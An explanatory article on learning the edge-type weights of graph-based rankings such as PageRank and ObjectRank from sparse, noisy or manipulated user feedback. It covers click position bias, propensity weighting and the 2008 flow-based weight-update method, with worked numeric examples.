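# Learning the weights of a graph-based ranking from user feedback that is sparse, noisy and open to gaming

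## What a graph-based ranking is and what its weights do

A graph-based ranking orders items using the links between them. The items may be web pages, scientific papers or products, and the links may be hyperlinks, citations or purchases. The best-known example is PageRank, Google's original method for scoring web pages. Its premise is that an item is important if important items link to it. The usual way to turn this into numbers is to imagine a surfer who follows links at random from item to item. An item's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

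Many graphs have several kinds of links, and someone has to decide how much each kind counts. A citation is probably better evidence of a paper's worth than a shared author, but it is hard to say how much better. At first, experts chose the weights by hand and checked whether the results looked sensible. The alternative is to ask users which results are good and compute the weights from their answers. Users know what they want, while experts often have to guess. But users seldom answer, make mistakes, and sometimes own one of the ranked items, which gives them a reason to answer dishonestly.

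### The random walk with restarts

Suppose the surfer is at an item u. With probability α, the restart probability, she jumps back to a fixed starting set. Otherwise she follows one of the links that lead out of u. Write P(u→v) for the chance that she then takes the link to v. In the simplest version she treats all links alike, so each of five links out of an item gets one fifth. Over many steps the share of time she spends at each item settles to a fixed value, the walk score r(v), and the scores satisfy the stationary equation:

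r(v) = α · s(v) + (1 − α) · Σ r(u) · P(u→v)

Here s(v) is the chance that a restart lands on v, and the sum runs over all items u with a link to v. An item gains more from a link if the item linking to it has a high score and few other links.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation* that the equation has exactly one solution when α is strictly between 0 and 1 and every item has at least one outgoing link. For items without outgoing links, they list repairs, such as linking the item to itself. A program can find the solution by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side, then putting the result back in, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. Equivalently, the surfer can be described as stopping with probability α at each step instead of jumping back, and an item's walk score is the probability that she stops there.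 With α = 0.2 she takes four steps on average, so items far from the starting set tend to score low.

The scores depend a good deal on where the restarts land. In PageRank, a restart is equally likely to land on any item in the graph, which gives a single ranking for everybody. In personalized PageRank, restarts land on one or a few chosen items, such as a user's own profile or the papers that match a query, so the scores reflect closeness to those items as well as general standing. Yang and colleagues note that PageRank is the average of the personalized scores over all possible starting items.

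Papers on PageRank use different symbols for the chance of following a link, which is 1 minus the restart probability. *Recommender Systems with Random Walks* (Semage, 2017) uses α, while many other papers use d and call it the damping factor. The usual d of 0.85 means a restart probability of 0.15.

### Edge types and weights set by hand

Unlike hyperlinks, the links in a database have labels. A bibliography, for example, records which papers a paper cites, who wrote it and the conference where it appeared. *ObjectRank* (Balmin, Hristidis and Papakonstantinou, 2004) adapted the walk to such databases, with restarts at the objects that contain the user's keyword. For the query "OLAP" (a family of techniques for analysing large databases), a paper on the "data cube" operator ranked first because of its links, although it does not contain the word.

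Each label is an edge type, and its edge-type weight sets how readily the walk follows links of that type. Balmin and colleagues call this weight an authority transfer rate. In their default setting, a paper passes 0.7 of its outflow to the papers it cites, 0.2 to its authors and 0.1 to the conference where it appeared. The two directions of a link have separate weights, and the reverse of a citation gets 0 because a paper gains standing when important papers cite it, not when it cites them. A paper divides each type's weight equally among its links of that type, so if it has two references, each gets 0.35. In the stationary equation, P(u→v) is the weight of the link's type divided by the number of links of that type that leave u.

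Eight weights applied to the whole bibliography, which had 13,700 objects and 101,500 links in one test set. Changing one weight therefore changes scores throughout the graph, including those of items nobody was considering.

Balmin and colleagues describe choosing the eight numbers by trial and error until the results are satisfactory, or leaving the choice to a domain expert. The longer journal version, *Authority-Based Keyword Search in Databases* by Hristidis, Hwang and Papakonstantinou, has the same procedure and numbers. Common sense gives some guidance for a bibliography but less for biology. In *Explaining and Reformulating Authority Flow Queries*, Varadarajan, Hristidis and Raschid (2008) ask how much authority should flow from a gene to a publication compared with a protein, a question that common sense seems unlikely to settle.

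Two small surveys suggest that users notice the weights. Balmin and colleagues showed eight database researchers top-ten lists from the default weights and from a version that treated all edge types equally, without telling them which was which. The researchers preferred the default by 5 to 3 on one query and 6.5 to 1.5 on another (half points are ties). Five doctoral students in electrical engineering, with a bibliography from their own field, preferred it by 3.5 to 1.5 and by 5 to 0. In total, the default won by 20 votes to 6, from thirteen people on four queries. This is decent evidence that some hand-picked weights beat equal ones, but the surveys did not test whether 0.7 for citations beats 0.5.

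The same surveys suggest that no single restart probability suits every query. For "XML", the database researchers preferred 0.01. For "XML AND Index", they strongly preferred both 0.15 and 0.9 to 0.01, presumably because few papers concern both subjects and those few contain both words.

A ranking can adapt to a person through its starting set or through its weights. Hristidis, Wu and Raschid call these node-based and edge-based personalization in *Efficient Ranking on Entity Graphs with Personalized Relationships*. A well-chosen starting set does not make up for a bad weight. Semage describes one team that recommended places to visit using a walk over a graph of friendships and past visits, and another that tried a similar graph and found that the method might be unsuitable because friends' preferences differed so much. A lower weight on friendship might have helped, but someone would have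 had to know that in advance or learn it from the users.

In the mid-2000s, methods for learning a ranking from users' judgments treated each item as an isolated list of features. *Learning to rank networked entities* (Agarwal, Chakrabarti and Aggarwal, 2006) describes how these methods ignored links, while PageRank and its variants used a "reasonable but arbitrary" walk and learned nothing from feedback. Agarwal and colleagues set out to combine links with learning from feedback. Varadarajan and colleagues later adjusted ObjectRank's weights using the results that a user marks as good.

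### A graph with three items

Take an item q that stands for the user's query. It links to item A by a "cites" edge with weight w, and to item B by a "shares an author" edge with weight 1 − w. A and B link only back to q. All restarts land on q, and α = 0.2. The stationary equation then gives three lines:

r(q) = 0.2 + 0.8 · (r(A) + r(B))

r(A) = 0.8 · w · r(q)

r(B) = 0.8 · (1 − w) · r(q)

Adding the last two equations gives r(A) + r(B) = 0.8 · r(q), whatever w is. Substituting this into the first equation gives r(q) = 0.2 + 0.64 · r(q), so r(q) = 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.556. Then r(A) = 0.444w and r(B) = 0.444(1 − w).

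| w | score of q | score of A | score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.133 | 0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 0.311 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.044 |

Changing the weight w leaves q's score the same and only changes how A and B split the remaining 0.444. Their order flips at w = 0.5. The restart probability α does not affect that order, because raising it lowers the scores of A and B by the same proportion and raises q's. If the restarts were spread evenly over all three items, as in PageRank, then at w = 0.7 A would score 0.336 and B 0.182. A would still lead, but by less, because B would receive a third of the restarts regardless of any link.

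### From a judgment to a weight

Relevance feedback is any information users reveal about which results are good by marking, comparing or clicking them. A pairwise judgment is a statement of the form "for this query, A is better than B".

Suppose a user looks at the results for q and makes that statement. The ranking matches her judgment if 0.444w is greater than 0.444(1 − w), which means w is greater than 0.5. The values 0.51 and 0.99 fit her judgment equally well, though the two items score almost the same at 0.51 and B scores close to zero at 0.99. If the ranking only has to get the order right, the same answer from a hundred more users would not narrow the range.

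Even the threshold depends on the graph. If q also cites an item C, A and C split w equally. A then beats B only if w/2 > 1 − w, so the same judgment implies that w exceeds two thirds.

To get more out of a judgment one needs an assumption about how people choose. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed one in 1959. Every option has a positive value, and a person picks an option with a probability equal to its value divided by the sum of the values of all the options on offer. One consequence is that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The rule is everywhere in the study of choice: Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, remark that every logistic regression on choices among discrete options assumes it implicitly. With walk scores as the values, the probability that a user prefers A to B is

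r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)) = 0.444w / 0.444 = w

If w = 0.7, seven in ten users should prefer A, so if only six in ten do, the weight is probably too high. A single preference for A has probability 0.9 if w is 0.9 and 0.3 if w is 0.3, so it makes the higher value more plausible without ruling out the lower one. For two options, the rule is the same as the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithms of the walk scores as its scores. That model is also the usual basis for fitting reward models, which score an AI system's answers, to human preferences.

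This is convenient, but walk scores are shares of an imaginary surfer's time, and there is no reason in advance to expect real users' preferences to divide in the same ratio. The match with w is also specific to this graph. With the second citation in place and w = 0.7, the probability that a user prefers A to B is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or about 0.54 rather than 0.7.

### Too little feedback, random error and manipulation

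Too little feedback leaves the weight undetermined, even when every judgment is accurate and honest. After one judgment for A, every value of w above 0.5 still gets the order right, so choosing among them requires a starting guess or a preference for moderate values. The problem is worse in a real bibliography because there are more weights, and many judgments provide little information about some of them. For example, comparing two papers whose scores come almost entirely from citations reveals almost nothing about the weight on authors.

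Random errors are mistakes that favour no particular item, such as misreading a title or tapping the wrong line. They make the preference between A and B look weaker, but they do not reverse it as long as most answers are correct. A user who honestly prefers B is not making an error. Under Luce's rule with w = 0.7, three users in ten prefer B.

Manipulated feedback consists of judgments or clicks that somebody gives, or induces others to give, to favour a particular item. Each one looks like an honest judgment or a slip. But they all favour the same item, and collecting more feedback doesn't fix the problem if the manipulator can add more too. Suppose 100 users split 70 to 30 in favour of A, and B's owner then enters 40 judgments for B. The tally is now even, the fitted w drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and A loses its lead. Because w belongs to the edge type and not to the single link, the change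 also affects other queries that use the same weights. Items that share an author with the query gain along with B, and cited items lose along with A, even though no one judged them.

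## Collecting judgments and correcting clicks for position

To get a tally such as 70 to 30 in favour of A, the operator of a ranking can ask people to grade results, ask them which of two results is better, or record what they click while they search.

### Grades, comparisons and clicks

A judge grades results by reading each one and giving it a mark, for example from 0 to 4. Chakrabarti (2007) points out in *Learning to Rank in Vector Spaces and Social Networks* that such marks give no order between two items in the same grade. Asking for exact ranks would not help, because to rank a web page fourth for a query, a judge would have to be sure that exactly three of some 20 billion pages are better.

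Expert grades are expensive, and for searches of private files they are hardly possible. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out two more problems. Experts usually judge only the most promising results to save effort, and the operator then treats the unjudged results as bad. Experts also have to guess what the people who typed the query wanted.

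Pairwise judgments are easier to make than grades, since many people can say which of two results is better without being able to grade either. But each judgment covers only one pair, and ten results make 45 pairs. If the operator picks the pairs from the current top results, the judgments, like the experts' grades, also miss items further down. Judgments from many people can also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores fits all three, so Chakrabarti wants fitting methods to tolerate some contradictions.

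Clicks cost almost nothing to collect and come from people who know what they were looking for. The Chinese search engine Baidu has released data on 1.2 billion search sessions, with expert grades for only 7,008 queries. But most sessions contain little feedback. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) analysed a sample in which the average session had about eight results and 0.69 clicks, and more than half had no clicks.

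Clicks also suffer from position bias, the tendency of users to click higher results regardless of quality. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) simulated clicks that closely match Baidu's real click rates by position. Users clicked the top result in 42% of cases, the second in 16% and the tenth in 4%. Some of this drop reflects quality, because a decent ranking puts better results higher, but it is hard to work out how much.

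### Clicked results against skipped ones

One early solution was to compare a clicked result only with the skipped results above it. If a user clicks the third result but neither of the first two, she probably saw those two and liked the third better, so her click yields two pairwise judgments. The click isn't used to judge the fourth result, which she may never have seen.

Eye-tracking studies in the 2000s by Thorsten Joachims, Laura Granka and others supported this reading. According to Joachims and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, users are more likely to see top results than lower ones, and judgments between clicked and skipped results are accurate.

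However, such judgments can only contradict the order on the page. Suppose that B is ranked first and A second in 100 sessions for the query q from the example graph. Every user looks at the first result, but only half look at the second. Users who look at a result click it 60% of the time if it is A and 40% if it is B. B therefore gets 40 clicks and A gets 30.

Each user who clicks A and not B produces a judgment for A. If clicks on the two items are independent, that happens 18 times. No user can produce a judgment for B, because B is listed first and has nothing above it to skip. The fitted weight w on "cites" therefore goes to 1. If the operator puts A first instead, the same users produce 8 judgments for B and none for A, and w goes to 0. Joachims and colleagues report that methods trained on these judgments tend to reverse the order on the page unless their designers add further rules.

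### Inverse propensity weighting

Raw click counts have the opposite fault, because 100 users looked at B and only 50 looked at A. If the operator treats the 40 and 30 clicks as votes, w is 30/70, or 0.43, and B keeps its lead.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, which is called the propensity. B's 40 clicks stay at 40/1 = 40, while A's become 30/0.5 = 60. The same 100 sessions therefore give three quite different weights:

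| Way of counting | For B | For A | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 40 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Clicked over skipped | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |

The correction rests on a simple model of a click:

P(click on y at position k) = p(k) · P(click on y, if the user looks at it)

Dividing by p(k) leaves only the second factor, on average over many sessions. This works if users have some chance of looking at every position, and if that chance depends only on the position.

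Joachims and colleagues use the same idea to score a whole ranking S that no user has seen yet:

R(S) = (1/n) · Σ rank of y in S / p(position where y stood)

The sum runs over every clicked result y in n sessions. A lower R is better because it means the clicked results rank nearer the top. For the order A, B the formula gives (30 · 1/0.5 + 40 · 2/1) / 100 = 1.4. For B, A it gives (40 · 1/1 + 30 · 2/0.5) / 100 = 1.6, so A should come first. Without the division by p, the values would be 1.1 and 1.0, and B would stay on top.

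The formula uses only the clicked results, so nobody has to decide whether a user didn't click a result because they disliked it or because they never saw it. With enough data, mistaken clicks don't change which ranking comes out best, provided that users who look at a good result click it more often than users who look at a bad one.

R depends only on the order of the items, so every w above 0.5 gives the same R of 1.4. We still need Luce's rule to get w = 0.6 from 60 against 40. R does not depend on how the ranking computes its scores, so walk scores would work. Joachims and colleagues used a weighted sum of features, and *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (Joachims, 2018) extended the method to neural networks and to other measures of ranking quality.

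### Measuring how often users look

A click log doesn't record where users looked, so the operator has to estimate the propensities. The cleanest way is to move results around. Suppose the operator moves A from second place to first in some randomly chosen sessions, and A gets 60 clicks per 100 sessions there instead of the 30 it gets in second place. The item and the users are the same, so second place must get half as much attention as first. Ratios like this are enough, because multiplying all propensities by the same number doesn't change which ranking has the lowest R.

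Joachims and colleagues corrected clicks for position on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21, and found that propensities fell to about 0.12. They then fitted the ranking's weights to about 7,200 clicks from 21 days. To compare two rankings, they mixed their results into one list and counted which ranking's results users clicked more. The corrected ranking beat the engine's hand-set weights on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It beat weights fitted to raw clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The test covered only one search engine and a few hundred queries, but the users were real and differences this large would seldom arise by chance.

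The estimated propensity need not be exact. In the example, A comes out ahead for any estimate below 0.75, since 30/0.75 = 40. The value of w is more sensitive to the estimate. An estimate of 0.25 would turn A's 30 clicks into 120 and raise w to 0.75. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities does little harm, but underestimating them can do a lot.

Small propensities can make the estimates unstable even when the propensities are accurate. At a propensity of 0.12, one click counts as more than eight, so a few stray clicks far down the page can swing the result. With little data, the uncorrected method did better in the simulations. The usual remedy is to set a minimum propensity, which steadies the estimates but brings back some of the bias. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), a method for ranking advertisements, divides by the sum of the weights to steady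 its estimates. It is designed to estimate propensities by shuffling 1% of the lists that users see, but its experiments only simulated this with artificial click noise.

### The test on Baidu's data

Researchers had tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks, which follow the model by construction. Baidu's release made a large test on real clicks possible. The team that published the data tried four corrections and found that, overall, none did significantly better than raw clicks. But Hager and colleagues found two problems with that test: putting the graded documents in random order scored higher than every ranking the team had trained, and the propensities came from a software library rather than from Baidu's own clicks.

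They therefore repeated the comparison with 1.8 million sessions and more careful tuning. Four ways of estimating the propensities all showed strong position bias. Correcting for it improved click predictions but hardly changed how well the rankings agreed with the expert grades.

Their main measure, DCG@10, adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. Random order scored 6.69. Propensity weighting lowered the score from 7.55 to 7.44 for a method that learns from one result at a time, and raised it from 7.84 to 7.89 for one that learns from whole lists. A third learning method scored 8.23 without any correction, so the choice of learning method mattered far more than the correction. But BM25, an old formula that scores matching words and uses no clicks, reached 9.54 and beat everything they trained on clicks.

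When Hager and colleagues trained entire language models on the clicks, the effects were larger but no more encouraging. A model that learned from whole lists of raw clicks scored 8.48, and adding propensity weighting lowered the score to 7.45.

The corrections may have helped so little because the experts graded documents from the top thousand candidates, while users had clicked only among the top ten, so the test included many documents unlike those in training. Baidu's existing ranking may also have been too good to improve using clicks on its own results. Or experts and users may want different things, which would explain why click predictions improved but scores based on the experts' grades did not.

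If the last explanation is right, the Baidu result is compatible with the live test on scientific articles, because the live test measured users' clicks and the Baidu test used experts' grades. Corrected clicks would then be a poor substitute for expert grades but could still show what users prefer. The Baidu data can't settle this, because that would require showing Baidu's users a new ranking and recording what they click.

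*RewardRank* (2025), which learns from whether a user clicked anything in a list, reports a score of 8.42 on Baidu's real clicks. That is 0.19 above the best uncorrected reranking method of Hager and colleagues, but still well below their figure for BM25. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) says current corrections still have limits that hinder their practical use.

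### When the order never changes

A more basic problem appears if B always stands first and A always second. The log then contains 40 clicks on B and 30 on A from 100 sessions, and several explanations fit equally well. Half the users could be looking at the second place and 60% of them clicking A, which would make A better than B. Or everyone could be looking there and 30% clicking A, which would make A worse. More sessions in the same order, however many, would not show which explanation is right.

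In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) worked out when the effect of position on clicks can be separated from the effect of item quality. They studied two-tower models, which many companies use to learn both effects from the same clicks. If the model has a separate quality score for each item and query, some items must appear at more than one position, and these moves must connect all the positions, directly or through other positions. If the model computes quality from features, it is enough that items with similar features appear at different positions. In simulations with a million training sessions, the model with separate scores failed to recover the position effect when the order was fixed, but succeeded once some of the lists were random.

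A graph-based ranking probably benefits from the second condition, because the same few edge-type weights produce all the scores and an item with a given mix of links may rank first for one query and fifth for another. But a model with few weights is also more likely to describe users badly. Hager and colleagues show that a poor fit biases the estimates, and that the bias grows when the old ranking consistently puts certain items in certain positions. In their simulations, weighting each observation by how rarely the item appeared at that position removed most of this extra bias. The weighting didn't help when the order was completely fixed, because each item was only ever observed at one position.

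### Giving unseen items a chance

Some items never appear. Suppose the page has room for one result and w is 0.45, so B takes the place and collects all the clicks. Propensity weighting can't help A, because A has no clicks to reweight. Fitting w to these clicks lowers it further, although users would have preferred A.

Pandey, Roy and colleagues, in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, call this entrenchment. They cite an earlier simulation in which a good new page took more than 60 times as long to be discovered when a search engine ranked pages by popularity as when people only browsed. They propose putting a few unseen pages at random places in the results.

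Pandey and colleagues tried a version of this on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw items strictly in order of popularity. For the other group, items that nobody had viewed yet appeared in random order from place 21 on. In the last 15 days, the share of "funny" votes among all votes was about 60% higher in the second group. Visits fell off with position much as they do on a real search engine, which makes the result more relevant to search. However, many items had equal numbers of votes, and Pandey and colleagues placed older items first in ties, which may have made strict ranking look worse than it is.

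For search engines, they recommend filling about 10% of places with pages that no one has seen, starting at the first or second result. Many of these pages are poor, and good established pages lose some visits. In their simulations of communities of different sizes and habits, the average quality of the pages people visited still rose in most cases. The gain was larger where pages lasted longer, and it vanished where the average page already got a thousand visits a day. The simulations assume honest visitors, but in practice somebody could create new pages just to win the random places.

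Learning an edge-type weight should require trying out fewer low-ranked items than discovering individual pages does. If w is so high that items with only a "shares an author" link never reach the first page, the operator gets no clicks on them and can't find out that the weight is wrong. But because these items all share one weight, she could learn whether users want more of them by showing a small random sample across many queries.

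## Adjusting edge-type weights from a few marked results

Correcting clicks for position takes thousands of clicks, but Varadarajan and colleagues designed their 2008 method for a single user who marks one or a few results as good. A program traces how those results got their scores, raises the weights of the edge types involved, and runs the query again. The user can then mark more results and repeat.

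The method works on ObjectRank2, a version of ObjectRank in which restarts land more often on items whose text better matches the query, as scored by a formula such as BM25. The edge-type weights work as they do in ObjectRank. Weighting the restarts this way improved results by only 3% in a survey, which Varadarajan and colleagues attributed to the short titles in a bibliography.

### Tracing where a result got its score

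If a user likes a result, she may also like the kinds of links that led to it. To find those links, the program follows links backwards from the marked item, then forwards from the items where restarts land, and keeps the links on paths from those items to the marked one. Varadarajan and colleagues call this part of the graph the explaining subgraph, because the system also shows it to users who want to know why an item ranks high. They limit paths to about three links, since longer ones carry less score and are harder to understand.

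The program then works out how much score each link contributed to the marked item. By the stationary equation, a link from u to x passes on (1 − α) · r(u) · P(u→x), but some of that score never reaches the marked item. Suppose x receives 0.3 from one item and 0.1 from another, and passes half of its score to the marked item and half elsewhere. Only half of each inflow should count, which is 0.15 for the first link and 0.05 for the second.

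In a graph with loops, cutting one flow changes others, so the program computes a reduction factor h for every item in the subgraph:

h(u) = Σ h(x) · P(u→x)

The sum runs over the links from u that belong to the subgraph, and h is fixed at 1 for the marked item. The program starts with h = 1 everywhere and applies the formula again and again until the values settle. The result is the chance that a surfer who starts at u and never restarts will reach the marked item before she leaves the subgraph. The flow credited to a link is then

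Flow(u→x) = (1 − α) · r(u) · P(u→x) · h(x)

In an example from Varadarajan and colleagues, a user searches for "OLAP" and marks the paper "Range Queries in OLAP". The item that links directly to this paper has an h of about 0.10. The other four items in the subgraph each have an h below 0.01, so nearly all the score that passes through them ends up elsewhere. The "data cube" paper is not in the subgraph because no path leads from it to the marked paper.

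### From flows to new weights

The program adds up the credited flow for each edge type and divides the totals by the largest one. The type that carried the most score therefore gets F = 1, and the others get less. Each weight then changes as follows:

new weight = old weight · (1 + Cf · F)

Cf sets the size of the step and is typically 0.5. If the user marks several results, the program sums their flows for each edge type before dividing. Finally, it scales the weights so that those leaving any kind of item add up to at most 1.

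Suppose a user marks A in the three-item graph while w is 0.5, and the program considers only the direct link from q to A. That link is a "cites" link and carried all the credited flow, so the weight of "cites" rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the weight of "shares an author" stays at 0.5. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so one mark moves w from 0.5 to 0.6.

The "OLAP" example has eight weights. Some of them concern yearly editions of a conference, because the graph has a separate item for each edition. The multipliers below come from comparing the published weights before and after the adjustment.

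| Edge type | Before | Multiplier before scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper to a paper it cites | 0.7 | about 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Paper to a paper that cites it | 0 | none visible | 0 |
| Paper to author | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Author to paper | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Conference to edition | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Edition to conference | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Edition to paper | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Paper to edition | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 |

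Only the weight from papers to authors ended up higher than before. The program also boosted the citation weight, but the weights leaving a paper then added up to about 1.24, so it shrank all eight weights by about a fifth to bring that sum back to 1. The citation weight therefore fell slightly, although it rose relative to the five weights that got no boost.

Varadarajan and colleagues say that the paper-to-author weight rose and the author-to-paper weight fell because the first type of link carried more score to the marked paper and the second carried less. But score that goes from a paper to an author can only reach another paper through an author-to-paper link, so both types should have received credit, and the example may contain an error.

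The method can also change the query instead of the edge-type weights. It adds words from the marked item and from the items that passed score to it, giving less weight to words from items further away. In the example, the query "OLAP" gained "cubes" and "range" at about half the weight of the original word, and "multidimensional" and "modeling" at very small weights.

### What the surveys found

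Varadarajan and colleagues first compared the two kinds of feedback in a test with five professors and PhD students from the database lab at Florida International University, none of whom had worked on the project. The participants searched a bibliography of 22,653 objects and gave four rounds of feedback. One version of the system changed only the weights, one changed only the query's words, and one changed both. All eight weights started at 0.3.

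A new ranking could look better just by moving the marked results to the top. To prevent this, the researchers removed every result that a user had seen or marked, then compared the original and changed queries on the remaining results. Changing only the weights worked best. Adding words to the query did not help, which the researchers attribute to experts already knowing the right keywords, though they note that this could differ in another field.

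Ten database researchers then tried the weight-only version on two queries each. They came from the university and elsewhere, including two IBM laboratories. This survey did not compare the weight-only version with any other, so it adds people and queries but no further evidence about which kind of feedback works best.

The first survey is weak evidence that feedback can replace an expert, because it started from equal weights. Balmin and colleagues had already found that users prefer hand-set weights to equal ones, so the starting weights left plenty of room for improvement. A harder test would have started from the hand-set weights and checked whether users' marks improved them.

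### Recovering the experts' weights

In the surveys, the researchers also tested whether feedback would lead the program to the weights that experts had chosen for ObjectRank. Four users each gave feedback on five queries, with every weight again starting at 0.3. After each round, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the experts' weights, which is 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

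The similarity rose over the first rounds and then fell, peaking sooner with larger values of Cf. The ten researchers in the second survey produced a similar curve. Varadarajan and colleagues call the decline overfitting, meaning that the program was learning the peculiarities of a few marked results instead of a general preference.

The rise is less impressive than it sounds, because eight equal weights already have a similarity of about 0.81 with the experts' weights. Doubling only the citation weight, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the similarity to 0.92. A high similarity therefore mostly shows that the program learned the importance of citations, which the experts could have specified directly.

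The decline in similarity may come not only from overfitting but also from the rule pushing w in the same direction even after it passes the experts' value. In the three-item graph, suppose the experts' w is 0.7 and users mark A once per round. With Cf at 0.5 and only direct links counted, w rises from 0.5 to 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84. The similarity peaks after the second mark and then falls, as in the published curve, although no mark was mistaken or unusual. With Cf at 0.9 it peaks after the first mark, and with Cf at 0.1 after the ninth.

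It is also unclear whether the decline did any harm. Users who moved away from the experts' trial-and-error weights may have been moving towards something they liked better. And if the experts' weights are the right target, an operator who doesn't have them can't use this measure to decide when to stop.

### Why the rule overshoots

The update rule does not minimise any stated error, so nothing makes the weights stop changing once they fit the feedback. Suppose ten users search for q, and in every round seven mark A and three mark B. Luce's rule puts w at 0.7. But if the program pools the ten marks and starts at w = 0.5, w rises to 0.55 in the first round and continues towards 1.

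If w starts at 0.25, the same marks lower it to 0.24 and eventually take it towards 0. This is because the link to B initially carries three times as much score as the link to A, so three marks for B bring more credit than seven for A. The outcome depends on whether w starts above or below 0.3, even though the users' opinions are the same.

The most serious problem with the method is that it rewards edge types partly for already having high weights. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that clicks could replace explicit marks, but that would probably make the problem worse, because high-scoring items appear near the top, where position bias brings them more clicks. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) warns of a similar loop in memory systems for language models. If retrieving an item makes it easier to retrieve again, mistakes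 can reinforce themselves. The paper argues this from the design of such systems, without experiments.

Longer paths cause a further problem. The calculations so far counted only direct links, but if paths can have up to three links, the surfer can also go from q to B, back to q and on to A. Because h leaves out restarts, every surfer who visits B counts as eventually reaching A, so h is 1 for B. At w = 0.5, the two edge types out of q then get equal credit, and a mark for A leaves w unchanged. Below 0.5, a mark for A lowers w. The effect should be weaker in a large graph, where most of the score sent to B would go elsewhere, and Varadarajan and colleagues also drop paths that carry little score.

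A drawback of dividing by the largest flow is that the leading edge type gets the full 50% boost whether the user marked one result or twenty. And since the rule multiplies the existing weights, a weight of 0 stays at 0. If the experts were wrong to give the reverse of a citation no weight, no number of marks could correct the error.

The program also does not use a user's dislikes, and it can lower a weight only indirectly, by raising others. Some newer systems that retrieve information for language models do use negative feedback. In *EvoRAG* (2026), a language model examines each path behind an answer and credits it if users found the answer right, or blames it if the answer was wrong and the path may have led to the error.

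*Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes a simpler scheme that counts each link's helpful and harmful uses. A link's weight starts at 1/2 and then follows the share of its uses that the system judged helpful. If seven uses in ten are helpful, the weight should settle near 0.7 instead of rising to 1. But each link has its own weight, so the system learns nothing about links it has not used, whereas one edge-type weight covers thousands of links.

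Two of the three people behind the 2008 method later took a more standard approach. *Learning to Rank in Entity Relationship Graphs* (Raschid, Sayyadi and Hristidis, 2019) treats the weights as parameters of a scoring function and learns them from examples. Sayyadi-Harikandehei's earlier dissertation, *Authority Flow-based Ranking in Heterogeneous Networks*, allows any of the usual error measures and reports good results from little training data.

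### Separate weights for each user

Users may want different weights. Hristidis and colleagues describe one user who trusts citations and another who believes that good authors almost always write good papers. The first might give citations a weight of 0.7 and author-to-paper links 0.2, while the second might choose 0.3 and 0.8. The 2008 method can produce such weights, or a domain expert could set them for each user.

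Updating the ranking after feedback is slow because new weights change the scores of the whole graph. On a bibliography with about 876,000 objects, Varadarajan and colleagues needed nearly two minutes for the first ranking and about half a minute for each one after feedback, when they could start from the previous scores, so they used a much smaller bibliography for their surveys. Hristidis and colleagues later worked with 1.7 million objects and 7.7 million links, where an exact ranking took 338 seconds on average.

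Their faster method, ScaleRank, takes about two seconds. It computes 1,000 rankings in advance, each with randomly chosen weights. When a user arrives with her own weights, it picks the rankings with the most similar weights (ten in most tests) and mixes their scores. The reason this can work is a theorem about mixing two surfers. If their walk scores are r1 and r2, and the shares β1 and β2 add up to 1, then β1 · r1 + β2 · r2 is exactly the walk score of a third surfer who follows links with probability

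P(u→v) = (β1 · r1(u) · P1(u→v) + β2 · r2(u) · P2(u→v)) / (β1 · r1(u) + β2 · r2(u))

At each item, the third surfer imitates whichever of the other two is there more often. In the three-item graph, mixing the rankings for w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 equally gives A a score of (0.133 + 0.311)/2 = 0.222, the same as its score at w = 0.5. In a larger graph, the third surfer's habits vary from item to item, so no single set of weights describes them. ScaleRank therefore looks for the mixing shares that bring her link probabilities as close as possible to those the user asked for.

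Hristidis and colleagues prove that the total error in the scores is at most δ · n · 0.85/0.15, where δ is the largest difference in any link probability and n is the number of items. This limit is of little use on a graph this large. Even a δ of 0.001 gives a limit of almost 10,000, but two sets of scores that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total.

Hristidis and colleagues measured how far items in the top 100 moved between the approximate and the exact ranking, on a scale where 0 means no movement. Over 15 sets of weights, ScaleRank averaged 0.12, compared with 0.30 for using the stored ranking with the most similar weights. The approximation can get worse when a few edge types have most of the weight. These tests compared rankings with each other and collected no user opinions, so they show that personal weights are practical to compute but not that users are better off with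 them.

*Edge-based Local Push for Personalized PageRank* (2022) presents an algorithm that speeds up the walk on graphs whose links have different weights. It mentions rankings with user feedback built into those weights as one application.

Even one set of weights per user may be too rigid. Chakrabarti notes that the importance of different links can change within a single search session. Two recent retrieval systems for language models, *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) and *MemORAI* (2026), recompute link weights for every query based on how well each link fits the query's meaning. This adapts the ranking without waiting for feedback, but a link that fits the query's meaning may not lead to what the user wants.

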